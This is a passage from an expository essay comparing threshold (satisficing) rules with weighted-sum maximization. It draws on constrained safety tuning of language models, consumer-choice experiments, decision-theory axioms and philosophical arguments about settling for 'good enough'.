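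Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with both kinds of update, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The new method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety when measured with those same models. But the researchers deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, so the result doesn't show how much the new method improves on a carefully tuned version of the ordinary one. They also didn't test a fixed weight.

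### Calculating the weight once

Chittepu and colleagues avoid these swings by leaving the language model unchanged and calculating the multiplier in advance. Their method, from July 2026, works as follows:

1. Collect several responses from the model to each of a small set of prompts.
2. Score every response for reward r and cost c.
3. For any λ, estimate the average cost if the model favored responses with a high r − λc. This average never rises as λ increases.
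4. Search for the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. If the limit already holds at λ = 0, use 0.
5. From then on, score new responses by r − λc and use those scores to choose among them.

The simplest method, best-of-N, generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers' calculation of the average cost applies to methods like this. For methods that pick one token at a time, they consider the calculated λ a reasonable guess.

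After the fourth step, the system no longer uses the threshold, only a weight on cost, which was 0.6 for the Llama model. A response with a reward of 5 and a cost of 4 then scores 5 − (0.6 × 4) = 2.6 and loses to a harmless one with a reward of 3. An equally harmful response with a reward of 6 would score 3.6 and win. The limit therefore holds on average, but a helpful enough response can still exceed it.

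Chittepu and colleagues compared their calculated weight, λ, with other values. The average cost exceeded the limit when λ was smaller, while a larger λ met the limit but made the responses less helpful than necessary. A developer who tried enough weights would have arrived at the same one, so the threshold's advantage here was finding it quickly.

The weight's measured effect depended on the kind of judge. Specialized scoring models rated the responses very harmful at λ = 0 and less helpful than necessary at λ = 2, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between 0, 0.6 and 2. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The researchers therefore trust the scoring models more, which is reasonable, but it means the case for the calculated weight depends mainly on one kind of judge.

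A weight calculated from one set of prompts may not suit another, just as the 10-hour agent's matching weight changed with its circumstances. As a precaution, the researchers suggest repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher results. Some of them have also worked on limits stricter than one on the average. One method requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and another constrains the whole distribution of safety scores, but both involve retraining the model.

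## Do people choose by thresholds?

Developers know which rule their learning systems follow because they wrote it, but researchers have to infer a person's rule from behavior. Most of the evidence comes from economists and marketing researchers, who study how people choose among products with several attributes, such as a camera's zoom and picture quality. Each attribute corresponds to a desire.

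### Two signs of a threshold rule

Researchers call a rule with a minimum for each attribute noncompensatory, because a surplus in one attribute can't make up for a failure in another. They call a weighted sum compensatory.

People who satisfice in Simon's sense should also stop searching at the first option that meets all their thresholds. Someone who wants the highest combined score has to look at every option, unless searching takes a lot of time, effort or money.

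Final choices alone reveal little about when people stop searching. Suppose a shopper always scans the shelf from left to right and takes the first product that is good enough. A maximizer who ranked the acceptable products by their position on the shelf would make the same choices. If the search order can vary, any choice fits the rule, because a researcher can assume that every product was acceptable and that the shopper saw the chosen one first. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, note that final choices can test the satisficing model only if the search order never changes. They therefore designed an experiment that also recorded what people did before they decided.

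### One threshold on total value

Students in the experiment chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, so working it out took effort. In a first version without a time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up 17% of the money they could have had.

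In the main version, 76 students faced 1,066 sets of options. They could change their selection at any time during two minutes, and were paid only for the selection they held at a random moment. Since they didn't know the moment in advance, they had a reason to always select the best option they had found so far. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, had worked out what a record of these selections should look like if people examine options one at a time. In that case, when the options are amounts of money, every switch should be to a higher value.

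For 68 of the 76 students, switches fitted this pattern better than at least 95% of simulated random switching. These students also tended to stop once they held an option above a certain value. With simple sums, the researchers estimated this value at $9.54 for sets of 10 and $15.54 for sets of 40. With complicated sums, the estimates were $6.36 and $10.84. The stopping rule matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. A self-imposed time limit would not explain the results, because students who found a high value early stopped quickly.

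A stopping level is compatible with maximizing, as in Simon's house-selling example. If each look has a cost, the best stopping level is the value at which the expected gain from one more look equals that cost. Caplin and colleagues show that this level doesn't depend on the number of options, but the students' levels varied with it. In the version without a time limit, their levels for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. Given the distribution of prizes, the lower level would be optimal if another look cost about 32 cents and the higher if it cost about 6 cents, although the sums were equally hard. The researchers suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations.

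In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose quickly among different numbers of options. People were good at picking the best of the options they had seen, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) tested satisficing and maximization outside the laboratory, using hundreds of millions of chess moves by experienced players. The effects of complexity on the players' choices matched the satisficing model and contradicted maximization.

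This evidence concerns a threshold on total value. The students wanted only money, and a larger addition in an option could make up for a large subtraction, so they behaved like a sum agent that stops searching early.

A model can easily blur the difference between separate minimums and a threshold on the combined score. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) assumes that a person has a minimum for each attribute, but then uses a single threshold on the total, set at the score of an option that just meets every minimum. For the 10-hour agent with equal weights and thresholds of 4, that total is 8. The option (0, 11) passes with a score of 11, even though it gives no friendship. So people may not have separate minimums even if such a model fits their choices well.

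In the model, a person's choice can depend heavily on the order of search. In one example, five options have scores from −2 to 2, apart from random variation, and the threshold is −3. The best option has a 99% chance of being chosen if the person sees it first and almost no chance if they see it last. In an earlier survey analysis, two of the same researchers had to assume that people read the options from left to right. They considered 944 possible satisficing rules and found that only a minority of respondents followed one.

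### Minimums for separate attributes

Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe's *A Satisficing Choice Model* (2012) is the most direct test of separate minimums. People chose among familiar brands of instant noodles while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. The paper's model accepts a product only if every attribute is satisfactory, with no trade-offs between attributes. The results strongly supported the stopping rule, under which people stop looking for alternatives once they find a satisfactory product. The model also predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit, which adds up weighted attributes and gives products with higher totals a higher chance of being chosen.

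Artinger and colleagues take the noodle study as a sign that people find attributes incommensurable even in such a mundane task. But the satisficing model also describes how people search, while a standard logit assumes that they consider every product. The satisficing model's better predictions could come from modeling the search rather than from leaving out trade-offs. A stronger test would compare separate minimums for each attribute with a threshold on the total score, using the same eye-movement data for both.

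The participants also kept looking after they had found a satisfactory product, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. Under that version, according to *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017), people should choose the last option they examine, unless they examine them all. Artinger and colleagues describe the extra looking as a verification phase. That fits a threshold rule if people are only checking that the product is satisfactory. If they sometimes switch to a better product they notice while checking, they are comparing products.

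*Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012) studied how people adjust several targets over time. Its 63 participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, trying to earn as much as possible in the long run. They knew only in general terms how the market worked, and their decisions took effect with delays. In each period, they could pick one or more short-term variables to control and set a target level for each.

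The participants raised and lowered their targets largely as Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation predicts. Those who more often chose variables that reflected how the market worked earned more, as did those who stuck with their chosen variables. These are correlations, so participants who understood the market better might have earned more with any method. Because the experiment gave participants a way to set targets, it is better evidence of how people adjust targets than of whether they would set any on their own. The participants' targets were also all means to one final goal, profit, whereas friendship and income matter separately to the 10-hour agent.

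People outside the laboratory often use a threshold for a single quantity. According to Artinger and colleagues, nearly all the used-car dealers in one study started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. In their own research on taxi drivers, they compared how well four satisficing rules and two utility-based models predicted when a shift ended. For the vast majority of drivers, a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income predicted best. They suspect that experience leads drivers to thresholds that balance income and leisure reasonably well. If so, a driver who tracks only hours or only income may still have weighed both income and leisure when setting the threshold.

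### Screening first and trading off later

People may use minimums to shorten a list of options and then weigh those that remain. If so, they are constrained maximizers, and the second stage depends on weights that Simon thought people lacked.

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built a model with both stages and applied it to a conjoint study of cameras. In a conjoint study, people choose among products whose features the researchers vary, which helps to separate the effects of different features. The model allows three kinds of screen:

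- A conjunctive screen requires a camera to pass on every attribute that the person checks.
- A disjunctive screen requires it to pass on at least one.
- A compensatory screen requires its total value to be high enough.

A camera that fails the screen has no chance of being chosen, and the choice among the rest depends on total value, with some random variation. The researchers found that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute.

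This is the strongest evidence here that people use minimums when choosing products, but it doesn't show that 92% of respondents are threshold agents, because the figure would include someone who screened on one attribute and traded off all the others. The researchers also inferred the screens from choices instead of observing them, so the figure depends on their model.

People may screen options just to save effort. Someone looking for an apartment might ignore everything above a certain rent because such apartments are rarely the best value. This limit is a shortcut, and the person would gladly consider an exceptional apartment slightly above it. For someone who can't pay more, the limit is a real constraint. Both people would discard the same listings on most days.

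A later study, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2006), compared two accounts of screening. Under elimination by aspects, people discard options attribute by attribute until one is left, without trading one attribute off against another. Under the economic account, they screen on attributes where they have an economic reason to, then use a compensatory rule for the rest. The economic model fitted data from a commercial study better than elimination by aspects did. But it did only about as well as a model with a plain conjunctive screen, which requires options to meet a minimum on each screened attribute, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either explanation of the minimums.

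### Why both models can fit the same choices

Suppose a buyer rates cameras from 0 to 10 on picture quality and zoom, rejects any with quality below 4, and picks the remaining camera with the highest total. Given one camera with quality 3 and zoom 9 and another with quality 6 and zoom 4, the buyer picks the second. A buyer who rejected nothing but gave quality twice the weight of zoom would also pick the second, because the weighted totals would be 15 and 16.

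Two other choices can rule out a linear sum:

- Between (3.9, 10) and (4, 0), the buyer takes (4, 0). A linear sum agrees only if quality's weight is at least 100 times zoom's.
- Between (5, 9) and (6, 0), the buyer takes (5, 9). A linear sum agrees only if quality's weight is at most 9 times zoom's.

No fixed weight satisfies both conditions, but a sum with a jump can still match the buyer's choice. Suppose the score is quality plus zoom, minus 10 if quality is below 4. A failing camera then scores less than 4 + 10 − 10 = 4, and a passing camera scores at least 4. Whenever at least one camera passes, this sum picks the same camera as the buyer.

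The two rules differ only if a camera has a zoom beyond the range in the study. A camera with a quality of 3.9 and a zoom of 25 would score 18.9 and beat one with a quality of 8 and a zoom of 10, which scores 18, but the buyer who screens would still reject it. A study therefore has to include extreme trade-offs to show whether people would refuse them, and ordinary products seldom involve any.

Some noncompensatory rules do leave traces that no combined score could produce. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, analyze a person who checks attributes in a fixed order and discards any option that is worse than another by more than a set amount. In a simple version, each attribute is good, neutral or bad, and a bad option goes out only if a good one is still available. Their numerical example works for three apartments, if the person checks location, then price,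 then size:

| Apartment | Location | Price | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | Good | Bad |
| B | Good | Bad | Good |
| C | Bad | Neutral | Good |

If a person chooses apartment A over B on price, B over C on location and C over A on size, the choices form a cycle. A combined score can't produce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Fixed minimums followed by a sum can't produce it either, because the cycle comes from comparing apartments with one another. A cycle is therefore evidence against a combined score but not for aspiration levels.

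Even the thresholds in this procedure can be impossible to detect from someone's choices. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, with finitely many options, it produces exactly the same patterns of choice as a much looser procedure. In the looser one, the person discards options in rounds, using any comparisons that don't form a cycle within a round, and an option doesn't have to be worse by a set amount to be discarded.

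*Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) identifies what would distinguish a satisficer with a single threshold on total value from a maximizer. The threshold can depend on which options are available, and a maximizer is the special case whose threshold always equals the best available score. Suppose four options score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With all four available, a person might accept anything scoring at least 1. Removing the worst option makes the choice simpler, so the person might then see that 3 is best and accept nothing else. The option scoring 1 is acceptable in the larger set but not in the smaller one, which can't happen if the person maximizes a fixed score. To observe this, a researcher needs to know every option the person would have accepted, but a single choice reveals only one.

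## Is it rational to settle for enough of each desire?

People may choose by thresholds even if it is irrational to do so. The objection to thresholds comes from decision theory, where several theorems imply that an agent with consistent preferences has to maximize a weighted sum. Most defenses of thresholds come from moral philosophers, who ask whether anyone has to choose the best option when another is good enough. These philosophers usually mean a single threshold for how good an outcome is overall, so their arguments may not apply to an agent that wants enough friendship and enough income separately.

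### When consistent preferences require a sum

The theorems start from expected utility theory, for which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms in the 1940s. An agent compares lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
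- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

An agent obeys all four axioms if and only if it maximizes expected utility. The axioms alone do not require this utility to be a sum over desires. For example, an agent obeys them if it maximizes the expected value of a utility that is 1 when every threshold is met and 0 otherwise.

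In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society in which each person's preferences obey the axioms, as do those of whoever judges for society as a whole. He added the assumption that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive.

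The proof uses the added assumption that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin flip between two lotteries averages their utilities, both for each person and for society. Society's utility is therefore a function that always turns an average of lists into the average of their values, and any such function has to be linear.

Harsanyi's theorem also applies to one person's desires, with each desire taking the place of a person. Suppose the 10-hour agent ranks lotteries over friendship alone by their average utility, does the same for income, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are equally good for friendship and equally good for income. Then it maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities.

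John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up utilities across a society ignores the distinction between persons, because one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. The objection doesn't apply to a single person's desires, and Rawls had no complaint about one person balancing losses against gains. Someone who neglects friendship for income loses the friendship but also gets the income.

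But the change also makes the added assumption harder to accept. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and the one between (10, 10) and (0, 0) both give friendship an even chance of 10 or 0, and both give income the same chance. The two flips are therefore equally good for each desire, whatever the utilities, so the assumption requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Someone who has little use for money without friends to spend it with would prefer the second flip. In a society, people's own utilities can reflect their preferences about how others fare, but a utility for friendship depends only on friendship.

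Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made this condition explicit for a single decision-maker in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An agent that obeys the axioms has an additive utility,

u = k₁u₁(v₁) + … + kₙuₙ(vₙ),

exactly when its preferences depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, and not on how the attributes vary together. They also gave a weaker condition, under which the agent's attitude to gambles on one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other. For two attributes with utilities between 0 and 1, this leads to

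u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.2 and each utility is the level divided by 10, the first flip averages 0.2 and the second 0.5. This agent satisfies all four axioms without maximizing a sum over its desires. An agent that needs both thresholds met departs further from a sum, because it only multiplies scores, each of which jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold.

We could still write the formula above as a weighted sum by giving the agent a third desire, for having friendship and income together. The level of this desire would be the product of the other two levels. Any utility can be written as a sum if the list of desires may include one for the whole outcome, so the theorem rules out very little until somebody specifies the list.

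Philosophers who think well-being consists in satisfied desires also need a rule for combining them. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, formalizes four such rules. Let D be a desire's strength and S how fully it is satisfied, from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Well-being |
|---|---|
| Totalism | The sum of D × S |
| Proportionalism | The sum of D × S, divided by the total strength of all desires |
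| Differentialism | The sum of D × S, minus the sum of D × (1 − S) |
| Anti-frustrationism | Minus the sum of D × (1 − S) |

If the desires stay the same and all have positive strength, the four rules rank options identically, because each of the last three is an increasing linear function of the first. Their rankings differ only when the person gains or loses a desire. Hemmerich's example is Beth, a prisoner who could either take a pill that removes her desire to be free or try to escape through a tunnel, which would probably work. Anti-frustrationism favors the pill, since losing an unsatisfied desire is as good as satisfying it, and Hemmerich rejects the view partly for that reason. An agent that lowers its aspirations when it can't reach them is open to the same criticism if it counts the result as a success. For example, lowering a friendship threshold from 4 to 2 makes more options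 acceptable but doesn't improve any of them.

### A minimum that nothing can offset

Some minimums are meant to be absolute, so that no gain in any other desire could make up for missing one. Continuity rules these out. Suppose an agent insists on 4 units of friendship and otherwise wants income. Let p be (4, 6.6), q be (5, 5.5) and r be (0, 11), with friendship listed first. The agent prefers p to q and q to r, so continuity requires some lottery between p and r to be exactly as good as q. But no such lottery exists, because any chance of r, however small, makes the lottery worse than q, and with no chance of r the lottery is just p, which is better than q.

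A jump in utility at the threshold doesn't by itself break the continuity axiom, which concerns small changes in probability, not in friendship. Suppose the agent's utility is its income, minus 12 if friendship is below 4. Income can't exceed 11, so a split that is certain to miss the threshold always scores below zero, and the agent never chooses it over one that is certain to meet the threshold. But the agent does accept some risk of missing it. If spending four hours with friends carried a 5% chance of leaving friendship just below 4, that split's expected utility would be 6.6 − (0.05 × 12) = 6, which is higher than the 5.5 the agent could get without risk by spending five hours.

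Without continuity, the agent maximizes a list of numbers instead of one. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities. The agent averages each entry over an option's possible outcomes and compares the options' averages lexicographically, so a later entry matters only when all earlier entries tie.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a case where two numbers are enough. They assume that one outcome is so bad that any lottery that might produce it is worse than every lottery that can't, and that continuity holds among the remaining, safe outcomes. A safe outcome gets a utility of (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the bad one gets (−1, 0). The average of the first number is then the probability of safety minus 1, so the agent compares its chances of safety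 first and considers everything else only if they are equal.

An absolute threshold for friendship fits this pattern if missing it by a little is as bad as missing it completely. If a small miss is less bad, the first entry can be friendship capped at 4, as it is for the lexicographic agent of Vamplew and his co-authors. Either way, an agent can insist on an absolute minimum and still have complete, transitive preferences that satisfy independence.

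If an agent ranks plans first by their chance of providing enough friendship, its other desires will hardly ever affect its choices, because two plans rarely have exactly the same chance. Such an agent would turn down a doubled income to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to its friendships. Most people accept a slightly higher risk of death to drive somewhere for dinner, which suggests that they place a very high but finite value even on survival. Shakerinava and colleagues regard lexicographic objectives as appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, and they grant that such cases may be less common in practice.

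Expectation thresholds are harder to defend, since they break independence as well as continuity. Suppose an agent maximizes average income but requires an average of at least 4 units of friendship. Offered (0, 11) or (4, 6.6), where the first number is friendship and the second is income, it takes (4, 6.6). Now suppose a fair coin is tossed after the agent chooses. Heads gives (10, 0) whatever the agent chose, and tails gives the chosen option. Picking (0, 11) yields averages of (5, 5.5), and picking (4, 6.6) yields (7, 3.3). Both meet the threshold, so the agent picks (0, 11) for its higher average income. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets no friendship because of what it would have received on heads.

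Independence also makes planning easier. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic agent in a finite decision process with discounting always has a policy that doesn't randomize and is best from every starting state. A constrained agent may have neither guarantee, as in Szepesvári's example, where the best policy had to randomize and depended on the chance of starting in Left.

### Choosing less than the best

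The philosopher Michael Slote argued in the 1980s that it can be rational to reject a better option because another is good enough. In one of his examples, you are no longer hungry after a good lunch and turn down a free snack you would enjoy. In another, a house seller accepts the first satisfactory offer, although waiting a few days would cost nothing and carry no risk.

Philip Pettit, replying to Slote in 1984, defended a much narrower view. He allowed a chooser to take a good enough option when the full set of options is unknown, which is close to Simon's rule for stopping a search. But when the chooser knows of a better option, Pettit thought that whatever makes it better is a reason to choose it.

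Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, makes the same point with two simultaneous offers for a house, $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory, so the seller can't justify taking the lower one on that ground: "since this is not a difference, it cannot make a difference either." He suspects that Slote's seller looks reasonable to us because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets. Stipulating that the risk is absent doesn't remove its influence on our intuitions.

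Schmidtz thinks settling for enough is often rational within one part of life, for the sake of the whole. A person who stops looking for a better house has time for children or a career. Schmidtz recommends limiting both the time spent on each pursuit and the benefit one insists on getting from it. With only a time limit, a person who set aside a month for house-hunting would keep looking for the whole month, even after finding a good house in the first week.

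This is a better argument for separate thresholds than for a threshold on total value. The 10-hour agent stops at 4 units of friendship because it can use the other six hours to earn income. Tucker (2017), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two reasons for choosing less than the best. The first is some countervailing consideration, and the second is that a merely good enough option provides what one really wants. He says defenders of satisficing tend to argue for choosing on the first basis, while critics attack the second. For an agent that picks (4, 6.6), income is the countervailing consideration. If it picks (4, 4.4) and sits idle for two hours, only Slote's more radical view could defend it.

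An agent can also stop at 4 without settling for less than the best. Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. If the agent wants 4 units of friendship and has no use for a fifth, then (4, 6.6) is its best option. Its friendship score rises up to the threshold and stays flat beyond it, and the agent can maximize a sum that includes this score. This kind of threshold needs no special theory of rationality, but the agent has to be right that it wouldn't enjoy a fifth unit.

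### Enough of what?

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka defends thresholds for subjective goods, such as pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, but finds them implausible for achievement. He thinks a happy person can probably become happier, but that nobody has a duty to make them so. He finds it plausible that, for subjective goods, the demand to improve a life stops once the life is reasonably good. But Bach or Einstein could have passed any ordinary threshold of achievement with a small effort, and it would be odd to conclude that they had no further duty to develop their talents.

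An agent with separate thresholds can accept both judgments more easily than an agent with one threshold on total value. It could require enough income and enough company, then spend the rest of its time writing as much good music as it can, which would make it a constrained maximizer. However, Hurka relies on intuitions about duty, which don't settle what is rational. Refusing a free chocolate bar isn't necessarily sensible just because nobody is obliged to eat it. He also claims only that the balance of intuitions favors each view for its own kind of good.

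Hurka also distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An absolute threshold is a fixed level, while a comparative threshold is a reasonable share of the best one could achieve. When even the best available result is poor, absolute satisficing requires a person to do everything possible, but comparative satisficing still requires only a reasonable share of that result.

The 10-hour agent's thresholds have all been absolute so far. Suppose instead that it has comparative thresholds, which require half of the most it could get of each desire. When an hour with friends produces one unit, the most it could get is 10 of friendship and 11 of income, so it chooses (5, 5.5). When an hour produces only 0.4 units, the most friendship it could get is 4, so it chooses (2, 5.5). With an absolute friendship threshold of 4, it had to give up all its income. Comparative thresholds avoid the worst trade-offs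 here, and the agent can always meet them by spending half the day on each desire. They can fail when the agent can't divide its time. If the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), none gives half the maximum of both.

Hurka, however, rejects comparative satisficing for subjective goods. The view would permit you to stop after relieving a reasonable percentage of someone's intense pain, even if you could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything. The same objection applies to a desire for food when half the food you could get is too little to live on.

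### Pointless losses

The permission to leave pain unrelieved is one case of a wider problem. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of satisficing consequentialism he formulates lets people bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. (Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are.) Suppose an outcome worth 10 is good enough, and an outcome worth 15 will happen if a person does nothing. These versions let the person intervene to bring about the outcome worth 10 instead.

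Separate thresholds have the same defect, since the plain threshold agent accepts (4, 4.4) when it could have (6, 4.4). If its friends had arranged to come over for six hours, it could ask them to leave two hours early and spend that time doing nothing.

Chappell replies in *Willpower Satisficing* that satisficing should set the limits within which a person maximizes, not how good an outcome must be before they may stop. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as any alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. A person may therefore do less than the best only to escape an unacceptable burden. Reducing 15 to 10 is wrong because it escapes no burden.

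Chappell measures burdens by how much willpower an act takes, not by how much you give up. Giving away a large part of your savings takes willpower if you have never considered it. If you had set up the same donation while sleepwalking, and a dream had won you over to the idea, letting it go through might be easy, even though you would lose just as much money. Slater objects in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that any limit based on effort will still permit too much.

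Chappell aims to keep morality from being too demanding. That aim has less force when only the agent's own desires are at stake, because nobody else is demanding that it see more of its friends. The structure of the reply still carries over, because a constrained maximizer of the sum never sends its friends home without gaining something else. An agent that maximizes income alone might, since it earns 4.4 whether or not they stay, so it needs a further rule that breaks ties in favor of friendship.

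The agent can also avoid pointless losses without weighting its desires. It can first discard any option that isn't Pareto-optimal, then take any remaining option that meets its thresholds. So Bradley's objection succeeds only against a threshold agent that skips the first step.

Neither repair removes the jump at the threshold, so the agent still prefers the job with (4, 1) to the one with (3.99, 11). The loss of income isn't pointless in Bradley's sense, because the preferred job offers slightly more friendship. But it is a terrible trade, and an agent can recognize this only if it has some idea of what friendship is worth.

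### The agent without weights

Simon's reply to the theorems is that they assume an ability his chooser lacks. Completeness requires comparisons, such as salary against climate, that he denied people can generally make. If he is right, the theorems describe agents who can make these comparisons, and his chooser can't follow the instruction to maximize the sum.

Schmidtz begins from a similar predicament: he must choose between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him. His friends suggest estimating the probabilities and utilities and multiplying them. He declines because he has "nothing but question marks to plug into" the calculation. He agrees that one should maximize the sum of benefits when they are known and commensurable, but when they aren't, there may be no best option. A person can still reject whatever serves none of their goals, and picking something is better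 than staying undecided forever.

Economists usually reply that choices reveal weights even when the chooser cannot state them. Someone who moves to a gloomier city for an extra $5,000 a year has shown that the better climate was worth no more than that to them. Enough such choices would narrow the range of possible weights to a single figure.

They do so only if the choices are consistent with one another, and a threshold agent's choices needn't be. Suppose both thresholds are 4 and it faces these options on two days:

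| Day | It takes | It passes up |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (4, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Tuesday | (5, 4) | (4, 6) |

All four options meet the thresholds, and neither day has an option that is better for both desires. Monday's choice maximizes a weighted sum only if income has at least twice the weight of friendship, and Tuesday's only if friendship has at least twice the weight of income. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so we can learn nothing from the choices except perhaps the order in which the agent looked at the options.

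But the same example also supports an objection. Over the two days the agent gets (9, 9), when the options it passed up would have given it (10, 10). It satisfies both desires less than it could have, even though it checked each day for pointless losses. Maximizing a sum with fixed positive weights prevents this. If another series of choices gave more of one desire and no less of the other, its weighted total would be higher, so it would have scored higher on at least one of the days.

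This is a good reason for an agent to behave as if it had weights, but it isn't evidence that the agent had them all along, because any positive weights would work. The agent could let Monday's arbitrary choice set the rate. If it took (4, 5) on Monday, it would take (4, 6) on Tuesday and end with (8, 11), which no other combination beats on both desires. The weights would then result from its choices instead of guiding them, and Simon could accept that without giving up his claim about what people know beforehand.

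Strict daily thresholds can waste even more. If an hour with friends produces 0.4 units on Monday and 1 unit on Tuesday, an agent that insists on 4 units each day gets (4, 0) and then (4, 6.6), for a total of (8, 6.6). If it had instead required 8 units over the two days, it would have worked all of Monday and spent eight hours with friends on Tuesday, for a total of (8, 13.2), which is the same friendship and twice the income. The longer period makes sense for friendship, which can usually wait a day. But a person who needs a minimum amount of water each day has to set a daily threshold, even if meeting it takes more time on some days.
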